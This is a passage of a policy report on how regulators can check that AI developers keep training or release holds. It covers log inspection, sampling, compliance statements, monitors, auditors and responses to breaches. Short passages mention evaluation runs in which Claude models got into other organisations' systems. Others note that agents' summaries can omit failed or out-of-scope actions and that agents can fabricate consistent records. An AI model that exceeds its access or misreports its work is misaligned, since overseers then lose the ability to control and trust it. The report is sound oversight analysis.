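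Suppose a developer has promised to stop training a model from 18:00 UTC on March 1. An inspector puts entries from several systems in order of time (the entries are invented):

| Time (UTC) | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 18:00 | Letter to the regulator | "All training of the model has stopped." |
| March 3, 04:10 | Job scheduler | Job "cleanup-7" starts on 512 chips |
| March 3, 22:30 | Staff chat | "new checkpoint is better at maths" |
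| March 4, 01:15 | Evaluation database | Results for checkpoint 212; nothing for 211 |
| March 4, 09:00 | Ticket | Request to extend "cleanup-7" by two days |

None of these entries proves a breach, but 512 chips are a lot for cleaning up files, and somebody tested a new checkpoint 21 hours after the job began. The inspector should ask for the job's code, its output and the missing results for checkpoint 211. The checkpoint might belong to another model that the developer may still train. The inspector should also check time zones, because a job that started at 17:30 on February 28 in San Francisco appears in a UTC log as 01:30 on March 1.

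Gaps are easier to find in records that are numbered consecutively. Other signs of missing documents are an evaluation with no matching training run, a busy chat channel that goes quiet for the days in question, and a deletion setting changed just before the hold. A regulator may also be able to treat missing documents as a separate offence. Sorainen (2026) reports that after an unannounced inspection of the online marketplace Temu in Ireland in December 2025, the Commission took the preliminary view that Temu had not complied with several requests about its IT systems and business records.

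In 2023, the driverless-car company Cruise gave California regulators an incomplete account of a crash. Comparing that account with Cruise's internal messages would have immediately revealed the omission. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said it had seen video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording.

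Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at the meeting, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had expected the video to show the dragging without any comment, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

The department suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. Other penalties took much longer. California's Public Utilities Commission, which Cruise had also left uninformed for 15 days, fined it $112,500 in June 2024. The federal road-safety agency imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September over crash reports that omitted the dragging. In November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General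 Motors, and losing the permits hurt Cruise far more.

Officials could have avoided much of this by leaving the meeting with a copy of the video. An AI regulator should likewise take the log file instead of relying on a presentation about it. It should also ask what happened after an event appeared to end, since Cruise's account was accurate only up to the first stop.

### How many records to read

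An inspector who can't read everything can draw records at random. Suppose a developer's register lists 300 training runs, of which 15 breach the commitment. The chance that the first record drawn is clean is 285/300, the chance that the next is also clean is 284/299, and so on. The chance that 54 records are all clean is

(285 × 284 × … × 232) / (300 × 299 × … × 247) ≈ 4.7%.

The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach by reading 54 records, less than a fifth of the register. The chance falls quickly when there are fewer breaches to find:

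| Breaching records among 300 | Chance that a sample of 54 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95% | 54 |
| 5 | 63% | 135 |
| 3 | 45% | 189 |
| 1 | 18% | 285 |

Sampling is good for detecting repeated violations but can easily miss a single forbidden run. If one such run would be serious, the inspector should read all 300 records, which would take 150 hours at half an hour each, or about a week for four people.

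The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every breach in the sample. If vague job names hide 30% of breaches, the chance of finding at least one of the 15 falls from 95% to about 87%. The calculation also assumes that the register is complete, so the inspector should check it against the scheduler before drawing the sample. The developer should hand over hashes of all 300 records before learning which 54 the inspector drew. Otherwise, it could alter the selected records before the inspector sees them.

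Sampling can fail altogether in larger collections. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. A random sample of 54 runs would have had about a 0.1% chance of including one of the three. For a 95% chance, an inspector would have needed to read roughly 88,000 runs.

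### Volume, and records that agents write

The AI Office couldn't read 140,000 runs by hand. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before it gained its enforcement powers. If all 40 did nothing else and each read 50 runs a day, they would need 70 working days. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission has since been adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain has called the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

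Inspectors can reduce the number of records they need to read by searching for a feature that every breach of a given kind must have. Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a configuration error, so a search for test runs with outside network traffic would have excluded most harmless runs. For less obvious breaches, inspectors can have an AI model sort the records, preferably one from a different company. They can test the sorting by secretly adding, say, 20 known examples of a breach to their own copy and counting how many the model finds. They should also read a random sample of the records it rejected. Finding no breaches in a sample of 300 would rule out only breach rates above about 1%, which could still leave up to about 1,400 breaches among 140,000 runs.

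Agents write many of the records themselves, and an agent's closing summary may leave out a failed step or an action outside its instructions. Inspectors should therefore start with logs from systems that the agent could use but not edit, such as the gateway between a cluster and the internet, then read the transcript, and treat the summary as a guide to both. Logs kept by outsiders are even better. For example, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, which investigators can compare with OpenAI's transcripts.

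AI agents also make records easier to fake. Inventing 300 consistent run descriptions, with matching tickets and chat messages, used to take many people a long time. Agents could now do most of it in an afternoon, so agreement among a company's documents is weaker evidence than it was. Extending the hash chain from access logs to tickets and run registers limits this kind of fabrication, because the developer would have to invent the records as it went along, before knowing what the inspectors would ask.

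### Privileged, secret and classified documents

A company may refuse to hand over confidential exchanges with its lawyers, but the limits of this *legal privilege* vary from place to place. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that privilege in the Commission's competition investigations doesn't cover exchanges with in-house lawyers, which US law generally protects. If the competition rule also applies under the AI Act, the Commission could read a memo by OpenAI's in-house lawyers that a US agency could not.

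Emailing a job log to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege protects what people tell their lawyers but not the underlying facts. The developer should list the date, author, recipients and general subject of each document it withholds. If the list includes 200 scheduler exports, an inspector can challenge the decision to withhold them, and a neutral person can rule on the dispute, as during a visit.

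Trade secrets seldom justify withholding a record, though they can justify controlling how inspectors read it. The developer can replace each project name with the same code in every record and leave times, accounts and chip counts visible. Inspectors can still follow "Project 14" from a ticket to a training run, and can ask for the real names of a few projects they choose at random. The most sensitive documents should stay on the developer's machines, such as answers to the Commission's August questions about protecting models from theft, which would be very useful to someone trying to steal one.

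Classified material needs other arrangements. The US government tests models' hacking abilities under a classified process, so a European inspector will not be able to read the results, and an American inspector without a security clearance could wait months to get one. The simplest remedy is to keep access logs and job records on unclassified systems from the start. If the model is also used on a classified network, a cleared official can examine the logs there and confirm specific facts in writing, such as that no account outside the agreed list used the model. Under a 1980 law, US judges can similarly let prosecutors give the defence an unclassified summary in place of a classified document.

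### What staff can add

Files seldom record why someone did something or what instructions a manager gave aloud. An engineer can explain that the name "cleanup-7" was a joke, identify the project it belonged to, and mention a second cluster that isn't on any list. Staff can also tell inspectors what they expected to change when the hold began. If the people who normally train the model were never told to stop, inspectors have reason to look more closely at the letter promising the hold.

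The AI Office can question staff during inspections of AI systems, although Fortune reports more broadly that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' employees during investigations. A commitment to put a model on hold is safer if it also requires the developer to make staff available for interviews within a day, wherever they work.

Inspectors should usually interview the people who ran the jobs first and then their managers, before the two groups have had time to agree on an account. They should start with open questions ("What did you work on that week?") and show documents later, because a witness who sees the documents first may just explain them instead of describing what they remember. It is useful to end by asking which files or people the inspectors have missed. The company's lawyer may want to attend but represents the company, so employees should be able to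 bring their own lawyer or talk without their employer present.

Some of the most valuable information will come from people whom nobody thought to interview. Whistleblowers can contact the AI Office anonymously through the Commission's online tool. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and an employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive may do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco.

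The specific whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. An accountant who notices an undeclared cloud bill during a standstill probably falls outside this protection. A safety researcher who sees the company give a harmless model to a thirteenth partner when the hold allows twelve might also fall outside it, unless the company has written the hold into its published framework.

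Securities law can fill part of the gap when a company makes promises to investors. US law prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements with staff illegally discouraged employees from warning regulators. A whistleblower whose tip succeeds can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. An Anthropic employee who knew that the training delay in the company's prospectus was false could report it to the SEC under these rules.

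Whistleblower laws that protect reports of danger, illegality or fraud may not protect someone who reports only a broken promise. The developer can provide that protection in the commitment itself by agreeing not to enforce any confidentiality clause or take any action against people who report a suspected breach. It would also tell all staff and contractors what it has promised and give them the regulator's contact details.

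Customers can also supply evidence. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes how companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission if they think its developer has infringed the AI Act's rules on models. A customer might notice a competitor's product giving answers that only the held model could produce. The channel doesn't cover a purely voluntary hold, but a regulator can still use the information to decide which account to look up first.

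## Compliance statements and outside auditors

A regulator won't have enough inspectors to read a developer's logs every day of every hold, so it also needs the developer's own compliance statements and, often, an outside firm to check them. British merger regulators use both, and their dispute with Facebook over its purchase of Giphy is the best-documented case of a technology company refusing to report as ordered.

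### What the statement should contain

In Britain, companies may complete a merger before the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has examined it. The CMA then normally issues an *initial enforcement order*, which requires them to stay separate until the review ends. Stratakis and Freedman (2025), in *Merger Control 2025*, explain that the chief executives of both companies usually have to sign a compliance statement every fortnight. The order sets the statement's wording, so a company can't choose what to confirm.

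According to the CMA's *Decision to impose a penalty on Facebook, Inc* (2021), the person who signs a compliance statement must know enough about the business to report on it and have enough authority to prevent a breach. In an AI company, these may be different people. A chief executive can stop a training run but probably doesn't know what ran on a particular cluster on a given day. The chief executive, or another executive whom the regulator accepts, should therefore sign on the basis of shorter declarations from the people who run the job scheduler, the access permissions and the cloud accounts.

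A fortnightly statement is too slow for AI. OpenAI's thirteen-day hold on GPT-5.6 would have ended before the first one was due. For a hold of a few weeks, the developer could sign one statement on the first day, one every week, and a last one when the hold ends. Each should include:

- the hashes of the model files in service, for comparison with the first day's record
- every account that could use the model, and the time of each change since the last statement
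- the number of requests from each account and, for a standstill, the chip-hour account
- every use of an exception, gap in the logs and unresolved alert
- the names of the staff who made the underlying declarations

An inspector can check these details against the records, which is impossible with a bare "we have complied".

A missing or false statement should be a breach in itself. Otherwise, a developer that had broken its promise would do best to say nothing and leave the regulator to find proof. The CMA can fine a company for a reporting failure without showing that the failure harmed competition or the CMA's review. The company's only defence is a reasonable excuse, such as an event that was unforeseeable or outside its control.

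A false statement should count as a breach even if the mistake was honest, but the penalty should be much lighter if the developer made proper checks and corrected the error quickly. If honest mistakes carried the full penalty, lawyers would soon add "to the best of my knowledge" to every statement.

### Facebook and Giphy

Facebook completed its purchase of Giphy, a searchable GIF library, on May 15, 2020, without notifying the CMA. The CMA spotted the deal itself and issued its order on June 9. The order followed a standard template and covered Facebook's business worldwide. For example, Facebook could not change key staff without consent and had to report any interruption to normal operations lasting more than 24 hours.

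The next day, Facebook asked the CMA to exempt its non-Giphy business from several clauses. The CMA asked for evidence of which parts of Facebook had nothing to do with Giphy. Facebook replied that the vast majority of its roughly 50,000 employees never dealt with Giphy, and in July it wrote that there was "no further information to be provided". It also missed a June deadline for answering 27 questions about the merger. The CMA concluded that it couldn't decide on the request, but Facebook reported as though the CMA had granted it.

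Over the following year, Facebook submitted 27 compliance statements, each with a letter from its law firm, Latham & Watkins, that limited what the statement covered. On key staff, for instance, Facebook confirmed for most of the year only that its senior officers and the heads of Instagram and WhatsApp had not changed. From December, it applied several other clauses only to "GIF-related activities", which it defined more narrowly than the CMA did. The CMA repeatedly warned Facebook. The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejected Facebook's challenge in November 2020. The Court of Appeal called the company "entirely the author of its own misfortune" when it upheld that ruling in May 2021.

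The CMA's main complaint was that it had been "left in the dark" about whether Facebook was obeying the order in much of its business, because the statements didn't cover those parts. When it announced the fine, the CMA said this had fundamentally undermined its ability to prevent, monitor and put right any problems.

One incident supports this argument. Facebook got GIFs from two suppliers, Giphy and its rival Tenor. During the CMA's review, Tenor was unavailable on Facebook Messenger for well over 24 hours, and people sent Giphy's GIFs instead. In its compliance statement for the period, Facebook reported no material developments. The CMA learned of the outage four months later, when Facebook submitted an economic paper citing it as evidence that users could easily switch between the two suppliers.

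Facebook argued that the order was impossible to follow literally, since it would have needed consent to change key staff in virtual-reality development in the United States, which had nothing to do with GIFs. It said it had been open about the limits of its statements, and that in another case the CMA had exempted Amazon from the same clauses within four days. The CMA answered that Amazon was buying only a minority stake and had not begun to integrate the business, whereas Facebook had already substantially integrated Giphy.

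Facebook had a fair point about the order's breadth. Once it supplied the evidence, the CMA excluded about 270 subsidiaries between December 2020 and February 2021, and it granted a broader exemption that June. But Facebook's openness about the limits of its reporting didn't solve the CMA's problem, because the Tenor outage concerned the supply of GIFs, the one subject Facebook said it was reporting on. Facebook had decided the outage was a minor glitch and not "material". The CMA found a breach but imposed no separate fine for it.

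In October 2021, the CMA fined Facebook £50 million for the limited statements and £500,000 for twice replacing, without consent, the chief compliance officer responsible for signing them. The total was more than 100 times any previous penalty of this kind, according to Skadden's *CMA Announces Fine for Breaching an Order* (2021). It was also more than the $53 million that Facebook's parent company, Meta, received for Giphy in 2023, after the CMA ordered the sale. But the £50 million was 0.09% of Facebook's global turnover, and the legal maximum was 5%. The CMA's *Decision to impose a penalty on Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022) records a second fine under the same order, of £1.5 million, in February 2022.

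An AI developer could copy Facebook's method by confirming that "our core API service" has kept the hold and saying nothing about research partners or subsidiaries. The commitment should treat any statement limited in this way as missing. In December 2020, the CMA suggested that Facebook list the actions that might fall under the order, which is a better way to handle disagreements about scope. A developer could likewise report that a subsidiary had opened an account for the held model and explain why it thinks this is allowed. The regulator would then know about the account while the two sides argued.

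The CMA took a year to settle what its order should cover. Most AI holds would be far shorter than that, so an AI commitment needs its exceptions in writing from the first day.

### Monitors in merger control

A *monitor*, which British officials call a monitoring trustee, is an independent firm, paid by the company it monitors, that checks whether the company complies and reports to the regulator. A British submission to the OECD describes compliance statements as the basic requirement and a monitor as an extra measure where the CMA considers one necessary.

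The CMA ordered Facebook and Giphy to appoint a monitor on June 19, 2020, and the monitor started on July 3, 24 days after the interim order. The monitor reported to the CMA about every two weeks, based on the dates of its fifth report (September 14) and its fourteenth (February 1, 2021). Facebook also gave it fortnightly declarations from staff about their own areas. In July, the CMA had the companies appoint a *hold separate manager* to ensure that Giphy ran independently of Facebook. An AI hold could give an outsider a similar role by requiring their approval before anyone adds an account to the held model's permission list.

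Facebook gave the monitor the same incomplete information it gave the CMA. In its fifth report, the monitor wrote that Facebook's approach had limited the monitor's role, and warned that Facebook might not be complying with the full order. This is evidence that a monitor will report bad news about the company paying it, but the monitor could do little about the missing information except tell the regulator.

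In July 2020, the monitor suggested by email that Facebook define which changes were important enough to report, as a starting point for producing statements without limits. Facebook later cited this email in its defence. It also said that the monitor had called its compliance programme strong and had no further suggestions, which the monitor had to correct in writing. The CMA replied that a monitor's approval never replaces its own consent. An AI monitor should therefore put any advice to the developer in writing and copy it to the regulator, and the commitment should state that only the regulator can grant an exception.

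The 24 days it took to get a monitor in place would be too long for most AI holds. A regulator could sign framework contracts with several firms in advance, check their conflicts of interest and train their staff on job schedulers and access logs, so that it would only need to name a firm on the first day.

### What an outside reviewer can confirm

An auditor of an AI company may test models, read documents and logs, interview staff and check whether safety controls work. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a serious problem for an auditor judging whether a model is dangerous. It matters less for an auditor checking a hold, who can compare a list of accounts with a log without knowing what the model can do.

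Accounting's distinction between limited and reasonable assurance suits a hold better than the four levels of assurance proposed for AI audits. Those levels tie deeper access to longer engagements, but checking a two-week hold takes deep access for a short time to answer one narrow question. In a *limited assurance* engagement, an accountant makes inquiries and basic checks and reports that nothing suggested the statement was wrong. In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the accountant tests enough evidence to give an opinion that the statement is right. A regulator could accept limited assurance for the weekly statements and require reasonable assurance for the final one.

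METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what a reviewer can learn from non-public evidence. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

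METR received the survey questions, some results of internal monitoring and details of Anthropic's follow-up with participants. Five people's initial answers had implied a higher risk, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the lowest probability participants could choose was "<50%", which covers everything from no risk to almost even odds. It found both problems by comparing the published summary with the material behind it, as an auditor would check a compliance statement.

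METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't rule out strong pressure on staff, though it had no reason to suspect any. It also didn't consider whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the evidence out of the published report. METR judged that the evidence in the report didn't adequately support the report's conclusion, but it agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated a key field of research. An auditor checking a hold will rarely have outside evidence like this, because public use of a model doesn't reveal whether staff used it on a particular weekend. The auditor therefore needs to choose which original records to read.

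The terms of the review would also need to change. METR started on March 6 and published on May 8, nine weeks later. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, though it did neither. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for expected corrections. It recommends that readers use the first, which lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. A developer that corrects a compliance statement should likewise have to keep the original on file.

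In another pilot that spring, companies could withdraw unannounced at any point before approving the use of their non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". If an auditor of a hold could also leave unannounced, the public could not tell whether the auditor had left or had found nothing wrong. The commitment should require the auditor to tell the regulator the same day if the work stops for any reason.

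### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for hacking, biological and chemical threats, and for gaining access to computer systems in unintended ways.
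2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The accord creates no legal duty, names no agency to supervise it and sets no penalties, according to the National Law Review. On December 3, the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI's business, agreed on deadlines with the administration. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by January 31, 2027. The companies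 will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The auditors may start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. They could help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. An auditor could also truthfully report that all the controls worked while the company was breaking a release hold, because the accord covers the safety of models and doesn't mention promises to withhold them. A developer could fix this by making the hold one of its internal controls.

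The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the accord, arguing that audits can find faults before they cause harm and that companies can adapt faster than a detailed regulation could. Companies can also choose an auditor without the government first licensing it, which avoids the delays and restrictions that licensing can bring. If something goes wrong, the audit record could help a court tell recklessness from an accident.

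Even Cato notes that companies outside the accord have no duties under it, and that nobody knows whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. The government has not said which sanctions it might use, and Cato fears that this leaves officials free to punish companies with little justification. The National Law Review points out that the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence, methods or reports, and that companies need not publish the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

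The accord may not stay voluntary, since it acknowledges that writing these steps into law may make sense. Its auditors could then become AI companies' regular auditors, so the terms of their first contracts may matter for years.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

Cato also relays an argument that publishing the commitments lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, punish companies that break them. US law prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the FTC has long applied this to broken privacy promises. The FTC would have to show that a promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The accord may help with this because it says the controls should give customers and the public confidence in the technology, according to Republic World.

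A company could reply that "robust internal controls" is too vague to be true or false. This argument is strong for the first layer but weaker for the third, because whether a company has an external auditor on December 31 is a matter of fact. A precise public statement about a hold would give the FTC a better case than most of the accord would. If a developer announced that only twelve organisations could use a model and then sold it to a thirteenth, customers who had relied on the announcement could identify the false statement.

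However, the FTC route is slow, and a first offence often costs a company little. The agency typically begins by ordering the company to stop, and it can seek large fines if the company breaks the order. In 2011 it charged Facebook with deceiving users about privacy, and in 2019 Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for violating the resulting order. The FTC could deter a developer that expects to make many public promises, but it couldn't stop a breach during a three-week hold.

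### Who selects, pays, reads and dismisses

Whether an auditor is independent depends largely on who controls the appointment and the report. In EU merger cases, for example, the companies propose a monitor and the European Commission must approve it, and they can't replace the monitor without the Commission's consent. The accord leaves the company in charge of nearly everything:

| Question | Monitor in a merger case | Auditor under the accord | Better terms for a hold |
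|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | The companies, with the regulator's approval | The company | The regulator, from a list agreed in advance |
| Who pays? | The companies | The company | The developer pays a fixed fee through the regulator |
| Who reads the report first? | The regulator | Not specified; a board committee receives reports | The regulator and the developer, at the same time and without redactions |
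| Who can dismiss? | The companies, only with the regulator's consent | Not specified, so presumably the company | Nobody without the regulator's consent |

The company pays in both cases, but a merger monitor is more independent because it reports to an authority that can fine the company, and the company can't dismiss the monitor for what it reports. METR's review of Anthropic's report did better on the second question than on the third. METR worked unpaid, but Anthropic read the draft and could have blocked it.

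An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is unclear which change mattered most, and AI auditors may have more of a reputation to protect. But the result is a good reason to avoid an arrangement in which the developer both picks and pays the auditor.

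A developer can also in effect dismiss an auditor by not hiring it again. A firm that nobody can remove during a three-week hold may still hope to renew its one-year contract with a large developer. The European Commission's check on its experts covers only past contracts. The regulator could also bar the auditor from working for the developer for a year after the hold ends, but few firms can do this work and some might refuse on those terms. Rotating the work among several approved firms would cost the firms less, and each would know that another might soon check its conclusions.

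## Judging the evidence and responding to a breach

The auditor's report, the inspectors' notes and the developer's statements will not always agree, and the regulator has to decide, while it is still reviewing the model, whether the developer kept its commitment. It can decide this without knowing whether the model is safe, because the developer can keep or break its commitment either way. If the regulator waits for the review to end, it will be too late to stop a breach. Officials who have just concluded that a model is dangerous may also read an ambiguous log more harshly than they would have before. The staff who check the commitment should therefore issue their own findings, perhaps weekly and for each clause, and revise them if new evidence arrives.

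### Four possible findings

A finding of *kept* requires complete records for the period and checks that would probably have revealed a breach. An absence of complaints is not enough. A finding of *breached* means that something the commitment prohibits happened, and that the regulator can name the clause, the time and the evidence.

A *technical lapse* is a breach of a clause that did not put at risk what the clause protects. For example, a compliance statement might arrive six hours late, or an engineer might give an unlisted account permission to use a held model and revoke it before anyone sends a request. The regulator should expect the developer to report the lapse and fix its cause, but should not treat a fourth late statement in a month as a technical lapse. The regulator has to classify breaches itself, because companies judge their own breaches leniently. Facebook, for example,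 decided that the Tenor outage was a minor glitch and left it out of its report.

When the evidence supports none of these, the finding should be *cannot tell*. On the public evidence, that is the right finding for OpenAI's hold on GPT-5.6 and for the training pauses of summer 2026. Writing "no evidence of a breach" instead would lead most readers to think that the developer kept its promise. The finding should also record why the evidence is missing. The uncertainty should count against the developer if it deleted its logs, but not if the regulator never asked for them.

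### What one alarm proves

Suppose developers break one in ten interim safety commitments, and a check flags 80% of the broken ones and 10% of the kept ones. Out of 1,000 commitments, the check correctly flags 80 of the 100 broken ones and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 kept ones. Only 80 of the 170 flags are correct, so a flagged commitment has about a 47% chance of having been broken.

| Result | Broken commitments with this result | Kept commitments with this result | Chance of breach |
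|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Two alarms from independent checks | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| An alarm, then a clean independent check | 16 | 81 | 16% |
| One clean check | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Two clean independent checks | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |

Nobody has data on how often AI developers break interim commitments, so the one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the meaning of an alarm depends heavily on it. If developers broke only 1% of commitments, an alarm would mean a 7% chance of breach, and if they broke 30%, it would mean 77%. Whatever the starting estimate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a breach by eight (80% divided by 10%), and a clean result divides them by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). Inspectors can report those two numbers, and the officials who decide can write down their own starting estimates before they see the result. If two officials then disagree about an alarm, they may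 find that they had different views of how likely the company was to break its commitment.

False alarms also accumulate. If a regulator runs this check daily during a thirteen-day hold, and false alarms are independent from day to day, about 75% of honest developers will trigger at least one. A regulator that ordered a shutdown after every alarm would therefore shut down most honest developers.

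The 88% in the table assumes that the two checks are independent. If both read the same access log, a software fault that labels some staff accounts as outside customers will cause the same error in both. If the second check repeats 90% of the first one's false alarms and 95% of its correct ones, it will also raise an alarm for 76 of the 80 broken commitments and 81 of the 90 kept ones. The chance of breach is then 48%, hardly more than after one alarm.

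Several clean results can share the same weakness, as when repeated visits all miss a well-hidden breach. Regulators should therefore count separate sources of evidence rather than checks. The developer's log, a cloud company's bill, a partner's own request count and an engineer's account are four sources. If staff compile a compliance statement from the log and an auditor works from an export of the same log, neither document is further evidence that the log is accurate.

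### How sure the regulator needs to be

The evidence needed to respond to a suspected breach depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *C* be the harm from acting against an innocent developer and *H* the harm from ignoring a real breach. Acting does less harm on average than not acting if the chance of a breach is above *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Answering a question takes an engineer a few hours. If missing a breach would do 50 times as much harm as losing those hours, the regulator should ask even when the chance of a breach is only 2%. If publishing dangerous weights would do ten times as much harm as another week's delay, the threshold for blocking publication is 1/11, or 9%, and one alarm puts the chance of a breach well above that. If withdrawing a popular product by mistake would do as much harm as leaving a breach alone, the threshold is 50%, and one alarm leaves the chance just below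 it. These ratios are rough guesses, but the regulator can end a delay, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

This arithmetic does not work for fines, which punish past conduct. If a regulator fined every developer that two independent checks had flagged, about one in eight of the fined developers would be innocent. In EU competition cases, the European Commission must prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. Courts would probably expect the same under the AI Act. The Commission's implementing regulation sets a standard of proof only for interim measures, which require a prima facie finding. American courts usually decide civil cases on what is more likely than not and require proof beyond reasonable doubt for a crime. In each system, the regulator would want direct evidence, such as a contract with the unlisted customer or a checkpoint that the developer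 saved during a standstill.

### Making missing records count

If the regulator had to prove everything, a developer that had broken its promise would gain by deleting its logs. A gap in the logs is more suspicious when honest developers rarely have one. Suppose that the regulator initially puts the chance of a breach at 10%, and that 40% of developers that break a commitment have a gap in the relevant log. If only 2% of honest developers have one, a gap raises the chance of a breach to 69%. If 20% do, it raises the chance only to 18%. Requiring backups and tamper-evident logs makes gaps rarer among honest developers, so any remaining gap is much stronger evidence of a breach.

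The commitment can treat a gap in the records as a breach of the records clause, but the regulator also needs to know what to assume about the missing hours. One option is to require the developer to explain the gap within 24 hours, with evidence from a third party, such as the cloud company's traffic records. If the developer can't, the regulator may assume that the restricted activity took place during the gap and act on that assumption, but may not fine the developer for the activity itself. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988) that the law may presume facts against a defendant even in criminal cases, if the presumption stays within reasonable limits and respects the rights of the defence.

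The European Commission's rules already penalise companies in minor ways for being late or silent. The Commission may disregard an answer that arrives after the deadline. It may treat a document as non-confidential if the company doesn't justify its confidentiality claim. It can treat an unreadable file as never received, but it must tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem. None of these rules lets the Commission infer a breach from a missing log, so the commitment itself has to allow that inference.

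### A ladder of responses

A regulator with only one severe penalty will hesitate to use it over a small breach. It needs several responses of increasing severity:

| Response | When to use it | EU power over models | US power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Any alarm, even a weak one | Request for information, Article 91 | By agreement; lying to a federal agency is a crime |
| Correction | A technical lapse, or records that disagree | Request to take steps to comply, Article 93 | By agreement |
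| Tighter checks | An alarm or a gap that the developer can't explain | Evaluation with access to servers, Article 92; live data feeds | By agreement |
| Interim order | An urgent danger and early evidence of an infringement | Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation | Export-control letter, if the law covers the conduct |
| Fine | Proof, after the developer has answered | Article 101 | Export law; state law or the FTC in some cases |
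| Restriction of the model | A proven breach or a serious risk that milder steps haven't removed | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93 | Export licence requirement |

Most of the EU powers depend on a duty in the AI Act or a systemic risk, not on the broken promise itself. In the US column, the federal government has few options between making a request and invoking export law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. An American regulator would do well to write milder responses into the commitment. For example, any unexplained alarm could automatically give the regulator daily access to the logs for the next two weeks.

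The commitment could also extend the hold by the length of any breach. If a developer opened a held model to the public for two days, adding two days to the hold won't undo the exposure, but it removes any gain from having launched early. The regulator should relax the tighter checks after a few weeks without another breach, since a developer that expects them to be permanent has less reason to cooperate.

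The regulator can skip steps. If somebody is uploading the model's weights to a public site, the regulator should order the developer to stop the upload before sending any questions.

### Hearings that outlast the breach

In the EU, a developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. It may send up to 50 pages of observations, plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and experts can see documents in the file that the company may not see, and they then have a week to ask for versions they can show their client. If another company objects to disclosure, the Commission must decide the dispute and then wait at least another week.

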